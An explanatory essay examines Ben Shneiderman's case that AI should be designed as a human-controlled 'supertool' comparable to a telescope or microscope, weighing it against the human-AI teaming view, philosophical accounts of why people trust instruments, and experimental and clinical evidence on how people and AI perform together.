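# Shneiderman's case for AI as a "supertool", like a telescope or microscope

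## What does Shneiderman claim, and where do telescopes and microscopes come in?

Ben Shneiderman is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and a founder of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers they can use well. He argues that software that uses artificial intelligence should be a "supertool", an instrument that greatly extends a person's abilities while the person stays in control. His examples of existing supertools include telescopes and microscopes. He contrasts supertools with AI agents, which are given a goal and choose and carry out many steps towards it with little or no human direction, and with robot "teammates", which work beside people as colleagues would.

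Shneiderman directed Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory from its founding in 1983 until 2000. His best-known idea is direct manipulation, a style of interface where users act on visible objects instead of typing commands. Stanford HAI's *Human Centered Artificial Intelligence Trusted Reliable and Safe*, the abstract of one of his talks, lists its elements as a display of the objects that interest the user, quick and reversible steps, and feedback after every action. For example, a user can drag a visible file to a picture of a trash can, see it go, and take it out again.

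As an undergraduate, Shneiderman wrote enthusiastically about AI, he recalls in *Human-Centered AI*, a Winter 2021 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. His views shifted when he taught data processing at a community college and watched students struggle with things that had seemed obvious to him. By January 1993 he was using a magazine column to oppose calling computers "intelligent", and that column already contains much of his later case. He wrote that the label would keep designers from imagining anything better than an electronic butler and give users an excuse when things went wrong. He also thought the label was false, because he believed a computer had no more intelligence than a wooden pencil.

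Shneiderman calls his positive program human-centered AI. It combines AI methods with design that starts from users' needs and keeps users in control. In his overview of the program, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2022) presents it as an alternative to both the dreams and the nightmares of popular culture, since both put machines in charge.

### Two goals, and what goes wrong between them

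Shneiderman gave the argument its present form in a June 2020 paper, *Design Lessons From AI's Two Grand Goals*, published in a journal of the engineering society IEEE. He divides AI research by its goal. Researchers with the emulation goal want to understand human abilities and build machines that match or exceed them. Those with the application goal want to use AI methods in widely useful products and services. His book renames these the science goal and the innovation goal. He considers both worthwhile, but he criticizes product designers who adopt assumptions from emulation research.

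A researcher who wants to understand human walking has good reason to build a robot that walks on two legs, but nothing about delivering parcels favors a human shape. Shneiderman thinks it is a mistake to treat resemblance to a person as a merit in itself and build it into products, where "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable" designs might serve better. The 2020 paper traces this mistake through four pairs of rival design metaphors, beginning with the "intelligent agent" and the "powerful tool".

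Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher, showed in many experiments that people respond socially to computers with human traits, and designers inferred that they ought to give computers such traits. Shneiderman calls this version of the mistake "Nass's fallacy" in *Hitting the Books*, which the technology site Engadget published as an extract from chapter 14 of his book. Nass and his colleagues had not considered whether another kind of design would let the same people perform better. That is a fair criticism of the inference, but it doesn't show that people would perform better with tools.

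Shneiderman draws his positive evidence from history, citing Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology. In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), Mumford described an "obstacle of animism": inventors start by copying living bodies, and their machines become effective once the inventors stop copying. Wheels carry heavy loads over long distances better than legs do, and successful airplanes have wings that do not flap. Mumford concluded that the least effective kind of machine is "the realistic mechanical imitation of a man or another animal", a line Shneiderman was already quoting in 1993. Shneiderman's book extends the pattern to robots. Machines for rescue, bomb disposal and pipe inspection mostly run on wheels or treads with a person at the controls, while human-like robots have succeeded, by Shneiderman's account, only as entertainment, crash test dummies and medical mannequins.

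Mumford's cases are about limbs and motion, where the rule that machines do better when they stop imitating people has held up well. Shneiderman also applies the rule to speech and thought, where his evidence is more mixed. In the 1993 column he called natural-language interaction clumsy and slow compared with direct manipulation, and he doubted that voice recognition would become widespread in offices, homes or schools. But in 2021, in Issues in Science and Technology, he named voice interfaces as the one humanlike design that had succeeded as a consumer product.

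### The telescope passage

Shneiderman brings up telescopes in section IV of the 2020 paper, under the heading "Distinctive Capabilities". The section is about robots as teammates, and he uses the comparison to argue against that metaphor.

Shneiderman's argument starts from a list of things that computers have and people lack: sophisticated algorithms, huge databases, superhuman sensors, displays dense with information, and powerful effectors (the parts of a machine that act on the world). Designers who have a human colleague in mind tend to reproduce what people can already do and leave much of this list unused. Shneiderman's example in the book is a team that designed a rescue robot to send its operators text messages describing what its camera was picking up. A person in the rubble might well send messages like that, but the robot could have sent photos or video, which would have given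 the operators far more detail in less time.

Shneiderman writes in the 2020 paper that technology can make people as much as a thousand times more effective, as microscopes, telescopes, bulldozers, ships and planes have done. An astronomer gets the full benefit of a telescope without thinking of it as a teammate, and none of the telescope's power comes from resembling one.

The number should not be taken as a measurement. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, slides for a talk at Stanford, Shneiderman (2019) had already listed "1000-fold improvements in capabilities" as a goal. He gave examples including photography, navigation, search and email, but no calculation. The book omits the figure. In chapter 14, Shneiderman lists the same five machines in the same order, but says they make people "astonishingly more effective" and calls them "familiar supertools". In both the paper and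 the book, the comparison is part of his case against AI teammates.

Only two of the five, the telescope and the microscope, are scientific instruments. They extend what a person can perceive, whereas a bulldozer extends what a person can move, and Shneiderman wants AI to do both. His usual formula is that supertools "amplify, augment, empower and enhance" people. Hoque, Shin and Elmqvist (2024) distinguished the four verbs with everyday examples. To amplify is to strengthen an ability, as a megaphone does for the voice. To augment is to add an ability, as eyeglasses do. To empower is to make possible what was impossible before, such as pushing a large boulder uphill. To enhance is to improve the quality of something a person can already do, as when a craftsman polishes a piece of work. A telescope does at least two of these, since it strengthens eyesight and reveals objects the naked eye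 can't see.

Shneiderman was making this comparison before his campaign about AI. In 2006 he likened software for exploring large data sets to Galileo's telescope, and added that the discovery of Jupiter's moons depended on Galileo's ability to understand what he saw as well as on the telescope. His 2019 slides list the microscope first in a series that continues with X-rays, MRI and other scans and ends with a row of question marks, under a heading about human creativity pushing past the frontier.

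In this passage, Shneiderman argues by example. His examples show that technology can produce enormous gains in human ability without being presented as a colleague, which should persuade a designer who thinks powerful technology has to look like a partner. They don't show that a machine built as a partner would produce smaller gains. Shneiderman supports that claim with cases like the rescue robot and with two more arguments that accompany the comparison.

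One of Shneiderman's arguments is about responsibility. He writes that computers are never liable or accountable, and he expects that to remain true in all legal systems. A fighter pilot is responsible for the mission no matter how much of the flying is automatic. Neil Armstrong had ample automation when he landed the Lunar Module, but he was in charge throughout, and the module "was not his partner". Shneiderman also approves of the US Air Force's switch from calling its drones unmanned or autonomous to calling them remotely piloted, because the newer name makes it clear who is responsible. He fears that talk of intelligent machines lets people escape responsibility. In 1993 he was collecting newspaper headlines such as "IRS Computers Err on Refund Reports", which he thought absolved the human operators by blaming the machine.

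This is a strong argument about who should be responsible for what a machine does, but it is weaker evidence of how much the machine does on its own. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite, even though the dog isn't a tool. Someone could agree with Shneiderman about liability and still think that some AI systems act on their own in a way that telescopes never do.

Shneiderman also argues that people are always the creative force in discovery, art and music. He points out that people author the scientific papers even when the research needed powerful computers, telescopes or the Large Hadron Collider. In the 2020 paper he objects to headlines that credit the Hubble telescope with a discovery made by astronomers using it, just as he objects to journalists blaming a machine in the tax-refund example.

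He is plainly right about Hubble, which gathers light while astronomers decide where to point it and work out what the images mean. But authorship is a convention about who may sign a paper, and it is a poor guide to how much of the thinking a machine contributed. If a program proposes the hypothesis or finds the proof, the convention needs a justification. Shneiderman argues that computers do not readily match the passion, empathy, humility and intuition that studies of creativity describe. The telescope comparison can't confirm this, because it is a claim about what computers can do.

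### From "powerful tool" to "supertool"

Shneiderman came to the word "supertool" gradually. His 2019 Stanford slides and June 2020 IEEE paper both use "powerful tool". In the September 2020 journal article *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) asked designers to stop portraying intelligent autonomous teammates and to describe "powerful tool-like appliances" and tele-operated devices instead. He then introduced "supertools" as his own term in a Winter 2021 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. A web page for his then-forthcoming book, *Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2021), describes people as "super-tool builders" and lists chapter 13 as "Intelligent agents and supertools". Oxford University Press published the book in early 2022.

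Shneiderman draws his main contrast, between supertools and intelligent agents, in Chapter 13. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022), an intelligent agent there is software that thinks like a human, and a supertool is powerful automation that complements and enhances its user's performance. *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, uses "supertool" more broadly, as an umbrella term that includes control centers and tele-bots, Shneiderman's name for devices that a person operates at a distance, such as surgical robots. Shneiderman himself groups cameras, cars, dishwashers and pacemakers as "supertools or active appliances". The pacemaker fits awkwardly in that group. Although it helps its owner, it runs for years without the owner's direction, and user control is supposed to distinguish supertools.

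The idea behind "supertool" dates from the early 1960s. Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, wrote in 1962 about "augmenting" human intellect, and Shneiderman's four verbs draw closely on his language. In J. C. R. Licklider's "man-computer symbiosis" of 1960, people likewise set the goals and judge the results, but a symbiosis is a partnership, so his idea is closer to the teammate metaphor.

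### Three claims in one

When Shneiderman says that AI is a supertool, he may be describing computers, forecasting which products will succeed, or telling designers what to build. He often moves between these within a page, and each needs a different kind of support.

Shneiderman claims that computers are tools, whatever anyone calls them. He puts this most plainly in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a March newsletter (Shneiderman, 2026): people have agency, goals and intentions, while any computing machine "is just a tool (or a supertool)". He had written this to Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information. Shah agreed about what the machines are but thought the phrase understated the practical stakes. He wrote that AI systems, unlike a hammer, alter what their users believe they know and reduce their motivation to learn, because companies deploy them as if they had agency.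 Another difficulty is that if lacking intentions is enough to make something a tool, then a program that works unsupervised for a week is as much a tool as a telescope, and calling both tools doesn't show how differently they behave.

Shneiderman forecasts in Issues in Science and Technology that future technologies are "more likely" to be supertools and active appliances than teammates, partners and collaborators. Maryland Today's *Op/Ed* introduces another of his essays, which compares the pursuit of human-like, independent machines to alchemy and says the real progress comes from systems that enhance human abilities. He took the same side in public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of MIT, who favored software agents. The telescope is most useful to his case as support for his forecast, because it is a precedent for a kind of technology that succeeded.

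Shneiderman tells designers to keep people in control, and he bases this on values. He calls it dangerous to start from machine autonomy, and cites stock market flash crashes, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. But he would object to some autonomous machines even if they worked perfectly. In Issues in Science and Technology, he imagines a home robot that clears the dinner table for an older person. He thinks the robot would erode the person's agency, and would prefer a small dishwasher built into the table or placed beside it, so that the person can slide the plates in.

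People can therefore accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, someone may expect AI agents to outsell every supertool and still think that companies should not build them. Someone else may believe that AI systems are becoming agents in the full sense, and want human control even more for that reason.

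## What would AI designed as a supertool look like?

Shneiderman's main advice to designers is that they can increase both human control and computer automation, rather than trading one for the other. He illustrates this with a chart that puts the two on separate scales.

### Two scales instead of one

The chart is his answer to a scale of ten levels of automation that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described in 1978. At the lowest level, a person makes every decision without help. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the highest level, the computer decides everything and ignores the person. The Society of Automotive Engineers later adopted a similar scale for cars, with six levels that run from no automation to a car that can drive wherever a human driver could.

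On a scale like this, every step toward automation reduces human control. In a February 2020 draft of the paper that introduced his framework, Shneiderman calls this trade-off unnecessary and complains that the scale makes full autonomy look like the goal. He had once accepted the trade-off himself. According to his June 2021 slides, the 1986 edition of his textbook advised "balancing" automation and human control, while the 2016 edition advised ensuring human control while increasing automation. Sheridan also had doubts, and remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected.

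Shneiderman rates technologies separately on automation and human control. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both. Cycling and playing the piano involve a lot of control and little automation, which people like because they enjoy getting better at them. Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers are highly automatic and leave people almost no control. Shneiderman accepts this because nobody has time to step in, but he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring. He wants most other AI products to combine high automation with high control, especially when the task is complex and poorly understood.

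Shneiderman's everyday example is the phone camera. It sets the aperture and focus, and compensates for shaky hands and bad light. The user sees the picture before taking it, and decides where to point the camera and when to press the button. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can tap on the person. Afterwards, the user can crop the picture or change its brightness.

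The camera shows that automation and control can rise together over a whole task. Each single decision still involves a trade-off, because at a given moment either the camera or the user sets the focus. The design works because taking a picture involves many decisions, and the camera handles the ones most users don't care about. Shneiderman said much the same in an interview for The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022), where he described automating some tasks and leaving people in control of "creative and personal preference tasks". Work is harder to place on the chart when it can't be easily divided into decisions to automate and decisions to leave to people. In hiring, for example, the decision people most want to control is the one an automated system would take over.

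It is also unclear how to measure either scale. Shneiderman's 2020 draft lists objective measures of control and autonomy as a topic for future research. Without them, placing a product on the scales is a matter of judgment. His 2021 slides put the elevator next to the camera as an example of high control, although a passenger chooses little more than the floor.

Shneiderman warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed it could not fail, so the manual didn't mention it and pilots had no training in how to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, so he recommends interlocks, which block an action until it is safe. A jet's reverse thrusters, for instance, engage only when a gauge in the landing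 gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

### Four ways to deliver morphine

Shneiderman illustrates the chart with devices that relieve patients' pain after surgery or in hospice care. The simplest is a drip bag that delivers a fixed amount of morphine, with little automation and little control. An automatic dispenser adds automation by varying the dose with the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors, but no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels.

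A patient-guided dispenser lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more medication. To prevent overdoses, an interlock typically blocks further doses for six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours. Shneiderman puts this device in the quadrant with high human control and low automation.

Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger and adds automation. Sensors and machine learning set a suitable dose for the patient and the disease, and patients can find out why the device limits their medication. Clinicians in a hospital control center monitor hundreds of the devices, deal with failures and study the records to improve the next model.

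The example shows well why someone would want both kinds of control, since the patient knows how bad the pain is and the machine can keep track of what dose is safe. But the patient in the fourth design doesn't clearly have more control than the patient in the third, because the machine now picks the dose. Much of the added human control belongs to the clinicians. Similarly, Shneiderman expects drivers to need less control eventually, as regional centers take on more of the supervision. This may well make cars safer, but it does less for the driver's sense of mastery, which is one of Shneiderman's reasons for wanting human control. The fourth dispenser is also a proposal, and the evidence he cites for safe and effective pain control is about existing patient-controlled devices.

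### Metaphors and products

Shneiderman thinks designs end up in the wrong part of the chart partly because designers start with the wrong metaphor for what they are building. His book offers a replacement for each of four common metaphors.

| Metaphor he argues against | Metaphor he prefers | Example | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent | Supertool | Navigation app | Compares routes on a map and picks one |
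| Teammate | Tele-bot | Da Vinci surgical robot | Guides the instruments from a console |
| Assured autonomy | Control center | Hospital control center | Monitors many patients or devices and steps in when needed |
| Social robot | Active appliance | Dishwasher | Chooses the settings and can stop the machine to add a plate |

"Assured autonomy" is the aim of guaranteeing that a system will behave correctly on its own. Shneiderman would rather have people supervise the system from a well-designed control room. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's reviewer noticed considerable overlap between the four pairs. Some of the examples also fit the idea of human control only loosely. Shneiderman's slides list NASA's Mars rovers as tele-bots, but radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so operators can't steer a rover in real time and have to send instructions ahead for it to carry out.

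Shneiderman wants what a review in Issues in Science and Technology calls "combined designs", with AI algorithms inside and an interface that people operate like a tool. In his 2020 draft, he compares the old dispute between artificial intelligence and "intelligence augmentation" to arguing about iron horses and horses. He also criticizes a Google design guide for telling designers to weigh automating a task against augmenting the person who does it, though he notes that, according to the guide, the two can work together.

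In *Automating the Path*, Elmqvist and Klokmose (2025) apply this idea to data analysis. They sort the uses of AI by Shneiderman's four verbs, though "augment" and "empower" are hard to distinguish in practice because a new ability usually makes some new task possible.

Wrangler, a Stanford program that helps analysts clean up messy tables of data, combines automation with human control. When an analyst selects part of a table, the program suggests changes the analyst might want and previews their effects. The analyst decides which changes to make and can adjust a suggestion before using it. A panel keeps a history of every change. Elmqvist and Klokmose warn that automated preparation can still lose data, for instance by dropping customers who have no transactions when it joins two tables.

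### What designers have to provide

Wrangler has several of the features that Shneiderman asks for. The first is a preview, which shows people what the system is about to do. McCarthy's (2024) review of the debate over tools and teammates, *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, quotes a formula from a 2022 exchange between Shneiderman and the human factors researcher Mica Endsley: "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". The person sees the options, starts one, and monitors it while it runs.

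Actions should also be quick, small and reversible. Shneiderman took this idea from direct manipulation, and in 2020 he included it in his "Prometheus Principles", along with feedback for each action, progress indicators and a report when the work is complete. Some actions, such as giving a patient morphine, can't be undone. For these, the system has to rely more on previews and interlocks.

Shneiderman also wants activity logs for failures that safeguards don't prevent. He models them on flight data recorders, and his slides call for one in "every robot". Investigators could use the logs to study near misses as well as accidents. Logs sometimes help people repair the damage too. Shneiderman notes that market managers with good records can often do this after a flash crash, in which trading algorithms lose billions of dollars within minutes.

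Shneiderman would prefer that people need fewer explanations after the fact. His slides contrast a report that explains a mortgage decision with an interactive display that applicants can explore in advance. His book recommends sliders that let people change how much weight a recommender gives each factor and see the effect.

Finally, Shneiderman asks for independent oversight, because he doesn't expect good interfaces to be enough. In a later draft, from February 2020, his examples include regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration, certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, accounting firms that audit companies, and insurers that compensate people for failures. In that draft he also changed "trusted" in the paper's title to "trustworthy", because people sometimes trust systems that don't deserve it. Such oversight would be just as useful for an autonomous agent as for a supertool,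 so his program is distinctive because of its previews and reversible actions.

### A control panel for chatbots

A chatbot's text box shows users very little of what the system can do. Many chatbots also refer to themselves as "I", which Shneiderman considers a mistake, according to the minutes of one of his lectures, PSW Science's *The 2,499th Meeting of the Society*. In March 2026 he proposed a different interface in a keynote at CHIIR, a conference on how people search for information, and described it in his 155th note to the Human-Centered AI group.

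In the interface Shneiderman proposes, users still begin by typing a request. A panel next to it lets them select goals, styles, tones and formats. They can then refine the request by editing the text or using further panels with buttons, menus, check boxes and sliders. AI would set the defaults and recommend options. Shneiderman bases the design on websites for reserving restaurant tables, flights and hotel rooms.

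Shneiderman mainly argues that people recognize options more easily than they recall them. He says ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles, but most users don't know about them, so they are unlikely to ask for them. He also designed the interface to remove any suggestion of a human-like agent, which he thinks makes it clearer that users are responsible for the results. He believes that with such tools, more people would take on ambitious tasks and experts would become "SuperExperts".

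Shneiderman's note reports no user test of the panel, so this is still a prediction. Chirag Shah, who discussed the proposal with him, suggested a design competition for a search interface that is useful and "measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window".

The point about hidden options is plausible, since nobody can choose a style they have never heard of. The comparison with booking sites is weaker. A restaurant needs the date, time and number of guests, while people ask chatbots for almost anything, and no panel can list all the choices that might matter. The proposal also mainly concerns what users ask for. Ryen White, a search researcher who expects AI agents to transform the field, wrote to Shneiderman after the conference that questions of control are especially interesting now that AI can tackle "long-running, complex tasks". When a task runs for hours, choosing the tone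 and format gives the user little control over what the system does along the way. Previews, logs and a way to stop the system would matter more.

### The case for teammates

Researchers who study human-AI teaming think such tasks call for a different approach. They argue that a machine has to coordinate with people as a teammate would if they work on a problem together and each depends on what the other does. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from a committee of US experts, counts an AI system as a team member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can work interdependently with others.

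The committee adds that a teammate doesn't have to be like a human, since people and animals make good teams. This is a serious problem for Shneiderman's argument that the teammate metaphor leads designers to copy people. A handler works with a bomb-detection dog because the dog can smell things the handler can't, and Shneiderman wants designers to exploit this kind of difference. McCarthy reports that critics accuse the tool camp of confusing "teammates of humans" with "human teammates". They also complain that its usual examples, such as cameras, GPS devices and surgical robots, are too simple for us to learn much from them about demanding work in which people and machines do many things at once.

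Shneiderman presented his case to researchers in the field at a National Academies workshop in July 2021. He thinks the word "teammate", however carefully it is defined, encourages designers to imitate human abilities. He also wants people to have predictable devices "for which they can take responsibility", and he thinks coordination is something people do with each other, while computers support them. His slogan in Issues in Science and Technology is "Humans in the group; computers in the loop."

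The complaint about simple examples is only partly fair, because hospital control centers and Mars missions are complicated. But Shneiderman's reply doesn't remove the need for coordination. A machine that works for hours on a shared problem needs a way to decide when to interrupt, what to report and what to do if someone changes the plan. A designer who calls it a supertool still has to solve those problems. The remaining dispute is over how much initiative the machine should have and whether it helps to describe it as a colleague.

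McCarthy finds the teammate metaphor more compelling. He advises designers to assume that users will see intelligent systems as teammates whatever the designers intend, since people readily attribute minds to machines. If he is right, removing the word "I" from a chatbot will help less than Shneiderman hopes. On the other side, *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study in the journal *Human Factors*, starts from the observation that the term "AI teammate" has spread faster than the evidence about it.

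Results on performance don't favor either metaphor. McCarthy cites a 2019 experiment in which chemists predicted the outcome of their task correctly about 66% of the time, a machine about 72%, and the machine guided by the chemists' intuition about 76%. But Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, reports that people working with AI tend to do worse than AI alone on judgments and decisions, and benefit more from working with it when they create content. That is awkward for both Shneiderman and the teaming researchers. Where a person's involvement makes decisions less accurate, the case for keeping that person in control has to depend on something else, such as responsibility or the value of doing the work oneself.

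## Is AI enough like a telescope for the comparison to hold?

A telescope is clearly a tool. It has no goal, and it points where an astronomer aims it. Physicists know how it forms an image, and anyone who doubts the image can check it with another instrument. The astronomer still has to decide what the image means. AI products share these features to very different degrees. The table compares four of them, including software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans and a coding agent, which writes and tests software.

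| Feature | Phone camera | AI reader of medical scans | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues a goal | No | No | Only in the sense of answering a request | Yes, one that the user sets |
| Goes where the user points it | Yes | Yes | Partly: the user picks the question but not what the answer covers | Partly: the user picks the task but not the steps |
| People understand how it works | Mostly | No | No | No |
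| People can check the output | Yes, by looking at the scene | Yes, with a biopsy or a later scan | Sometimes, with another source | Often, by testing the program |
| Leaves judgment to the user | Mostly | Partly: a doctor decides, but after seeing the marks | Depends on the user | Mostly before and after the work |

The phone camera, Shneiderman's favorite everyday example, comes close to a telescope in every row. The coding agent is much less like one. It comes closest in the row about checking, but even there, tests only catch the faults that somebody thought to test for.

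In breast screening, the X-ray machine does the telescope's job, because it shows what no eye could see unaided. The AI that reads the X-rays seems more like a telescope than other AI tools do, since it also helps a professional see. But it does so by examining the image and rating how likely it is to show cancer, which is a radiologist's job. It takes over part of the observer's work, as does a chatbot that summarizes a report or an agent that decides how to fix a bug.

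Shneiderman doesn't need AI to match a telescope in every respect. Besides the pacemaker, Shneiderman's October 2021 slides count a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and a thermostat as "active appliances", and both run for long periods with nobody directing them. People don't look through a Roomba as they do a telescope, but both can be useful without being anyone's colleague. Most of Shneiderman's argument rests on this point, which is much weaker than the telescope comparison suggests, because someone can agree that a coding agent isn't a teammate and still have no reason to trust it as an astronomer trusts a telescope.

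### Why people trust instruments

People trusted telescopes long before they understood how they worked. Duede (2022) points out in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how their lenses magnified, and that the optics of the time could not explain refraction. Galileo kept improving his telescopes anyway. So the comparison can't be ruled out just because nobody fully understands how an AI system works.

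In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, the philosopher Ian Hacking argues that trust in an instrument comes mostly from using it. Biologists rarely know enough optics to satisfy a physicist, but they learn by practice to tell real structures from artifacts (features that the instrument or sample preparation creates). For example, they inject fluid into part of a cell and watch the needle go in.

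Hacking's main example is a set of small dots seen in blood platelets under an electron microscope. His mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artifacts. Skaer mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so that he could find the same spot under a different microscope. He then compared electron images with images from a fluorescence microscope, which detects light that the sample re-emits. The dots were in the same places, and Skaer knew within five minutes that he had been wrong. The two processes have almost no physics in common, so it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false pattern.

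The grid provides a further check. Manufacturers draw the grid and its letters large, then shrink them photographically, so they know what a microscope should show. A dozen kinds of microscope all show the same letters.

Microscopes took a long time to earn this kind of trust. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow one in his laboratory, which Hacking considers sensible because the instruments of the day produced so many artifacts. AI might earn trust in a similar way. Mitchell (2019) argues in *Instrumental Perspectivism* that scientists should judge it by the standards they already apply to instruments. She compares it with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, which uses magnetic fields to determine how the atoms in a protein are arranged. Scientists trust NMR because they have a theory of how it works, other laboratories can repeat the results, and other methods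 agree with it. The turning point came in 1970, when Kurt Wüthrich showed that NMR and X-ray studies could yield similar structures, even though NMR uses proteins in solution and X-ray studies use crystals.

Mitchell is right that these standards apply to AI, but agreement between independent methods is harder to get. Two microscopes that rely on different physics are unlikely to share a fault, whereas two chatbots trained on much of the same text can easily share one, so their agreement is weaker evidence. A biopsy is a better check on an AI that reads scans because it examines the tissue itself.

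### Computation that nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys makes a careful case for treating computers as extensions of human abilities in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*. According to Thagard's review of the same title, Humphreys holds that computation extends what people can calculate, much as instruments extend what they can observe. This is close to Shneiderman's view.

But Humphreys also sees an important difference between telescopes and computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether to believe the result, and *essentially* opaque if the limits of the human mind mean that person could never know them all. Galileo's telescope was opaque to him because nobody had yet worked out the optics, which later physicists did. Most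 computer simulations are opaque because they have more steps than any person or group could follow. Humphreys concludes that computational science "push[es] humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise", which is roughly the opposite of what Shneiderman wants AI to do.

Duede thinks that scientists can live with this in a simulation, because they know the equations and have good reasons to trust the methods for solving them. He doesn't think this carries over to deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, in which a program adjusts a very large number of internal values until its outputs fit a set of examples. His argument depends on two ways in which an instrument can be reliable:

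- **A physical process connects it to the world.** Mercury expands when it gets warmer, and glass bends light the same way every time. Such an instrument can be reliable even if nobody knows why it works.
- **It carries out a procedure that people have good reason to trust.** A simulation is reliable if the equations and the methods for solving them are sound.

According to Duede, a deep learning model doesn't qualify in either way. Its output depends on a mathematical function learned from data, and no law of nature guarantees that the function is right. People can read every number in the function, but they can't state the general rules it follows, so they can't check whether those rules are sound.

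A good test record is limited evidence that a model will be reliable. Duede notes that models with equally good test scores can behave very differently on new data, and that scientists don't know in advance when a model will fail. He still believes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but he argues that this requires a new kind of justification, which he expects to come partly from experiments on the models themselves.

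Shneiderman's argument is stronger for some products than for others. *Experience generalized*, a chapter on empiricism in science, argues that an instrument gets its authority from its physical connection to the thing under study, whether or not it resembles human sight. An AI that reads X-ray scans has at least an indirect connection of this kind, because the scans are made by X-rays that passed through the patient. A chatbot answering from memory is connected to its subject mainly through what people have written about it.

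An essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) argues that people are opaque too, and often can't see into their own minds either. Duede argues that scientists don't need to see into an expert's mind, because experts give evidence and reasons that others can evaluate. In 2022 he could say that deep learning models offered nothing comparable. Chatbots now write out long arguments, and readers can judge whether an argument is good even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Duede accepts that opacity doesn't matter where people can verify the output independently. For example, a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how a person or a model came up with it.

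Checking is therefore the most important row in the table, and the case for trusting AI varies from task to task, even for the same product. A user can run a short program written by a chatbot to see if it works, but may have no way to test the chatbot's career advice.

Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the view that scientists can trust only agents who can take responsibility for their actions and choices. If that is correct, Shneiderman is right that AI is not a colleague, but it doesn't follow that AI is an instrument. Duede argues that deep learning is neither, a possibility that Shneiderman's choice between tools and teammates excludes.

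### Does AI amplify skill or take it over?

Shneiderman says that supertools amplify human abilities. In *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a review of his book, the philosopher Gloria Andrada objects that people who can do more with a machine have not always become more able. They may have handed an ability over to it and become less flexible as a result. Her example is GPS, because growing evidence suggests that it can weaken people's ability to find their own way. Shneiderman uses navigation apps as an example of a supertool, which is awkward because choosing between routes on a screen keeps drivers in control without teaching them the way.

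Andrada agrees with Shneiderman that interfaces should enhance control, because having an ability involves being able to regulate it. She would add information about how each technology affects its users' minds.

Telescopes don't raise this problem to the same degree. Using one doesn't weaken an astronomer's eyesight, and scientific instruments usually demand new skills. Hacking says that a beginner at a microscope can't tell a dust particle from a fruit fly's salivary gland. Many AI products, by contrast, appeal to people because they take so little skill to use.

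In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2026) offers useful terms for comparing AI with a telescope. She treats AI as a relationship in which a machine appears to do some of a person's thinking, and her examples include the abacus, the alarm clock and neural networks. The relationship can be enhancement (beneficial), replacement (neutral) or displacement (harmful). Because she classifies relationships instead of devices, the same product could enhance one person's thinking and displace another's.

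*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on amplification. It combines the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and the two did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by about 0.23. The losses were mainly in decisions and the gains in creating content, as in Tong's review.

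Shneiderman can fairly claim the comparison with people alone as support, since amplification means that people do better with the tool than without it. The comparison with AI alone has no equivalent in astronomy, because a traditional telescope can't observe anything by itself.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the person was stronger at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Current AI systems are stronger at many tasks than the ones in those experiments, so if the pattern still holds, a person's involvement now lowers the quality of the result in more tasks. Tong attributes the losses in decision-making partly to people trusting AI too much or too little, and partly to deskilling, in which people lose their own ability by relying on a machine.

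A large trial has since shown that combining AI with radiologists can work well in medical practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on about 106,000 women in Sweden who were randomly assigned to two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, the usual practice in Sweden. In the other, AI rated each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk.

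Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had already shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report on the trial by the medical news site ecancer.

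This is strong evidence that AI can improve screening while doctors keep the final decision. The trial doesn't show how much the doctors contribute, because it had no group in which AI read the scans alone. The results also fit more than one of Guest's terms. The AI may have enhanced the work of the radiologist who read the scan, but for most women it replaced the second reader. The trial also didn't measure how well the radiologists would read scans if they stopped using the AI.

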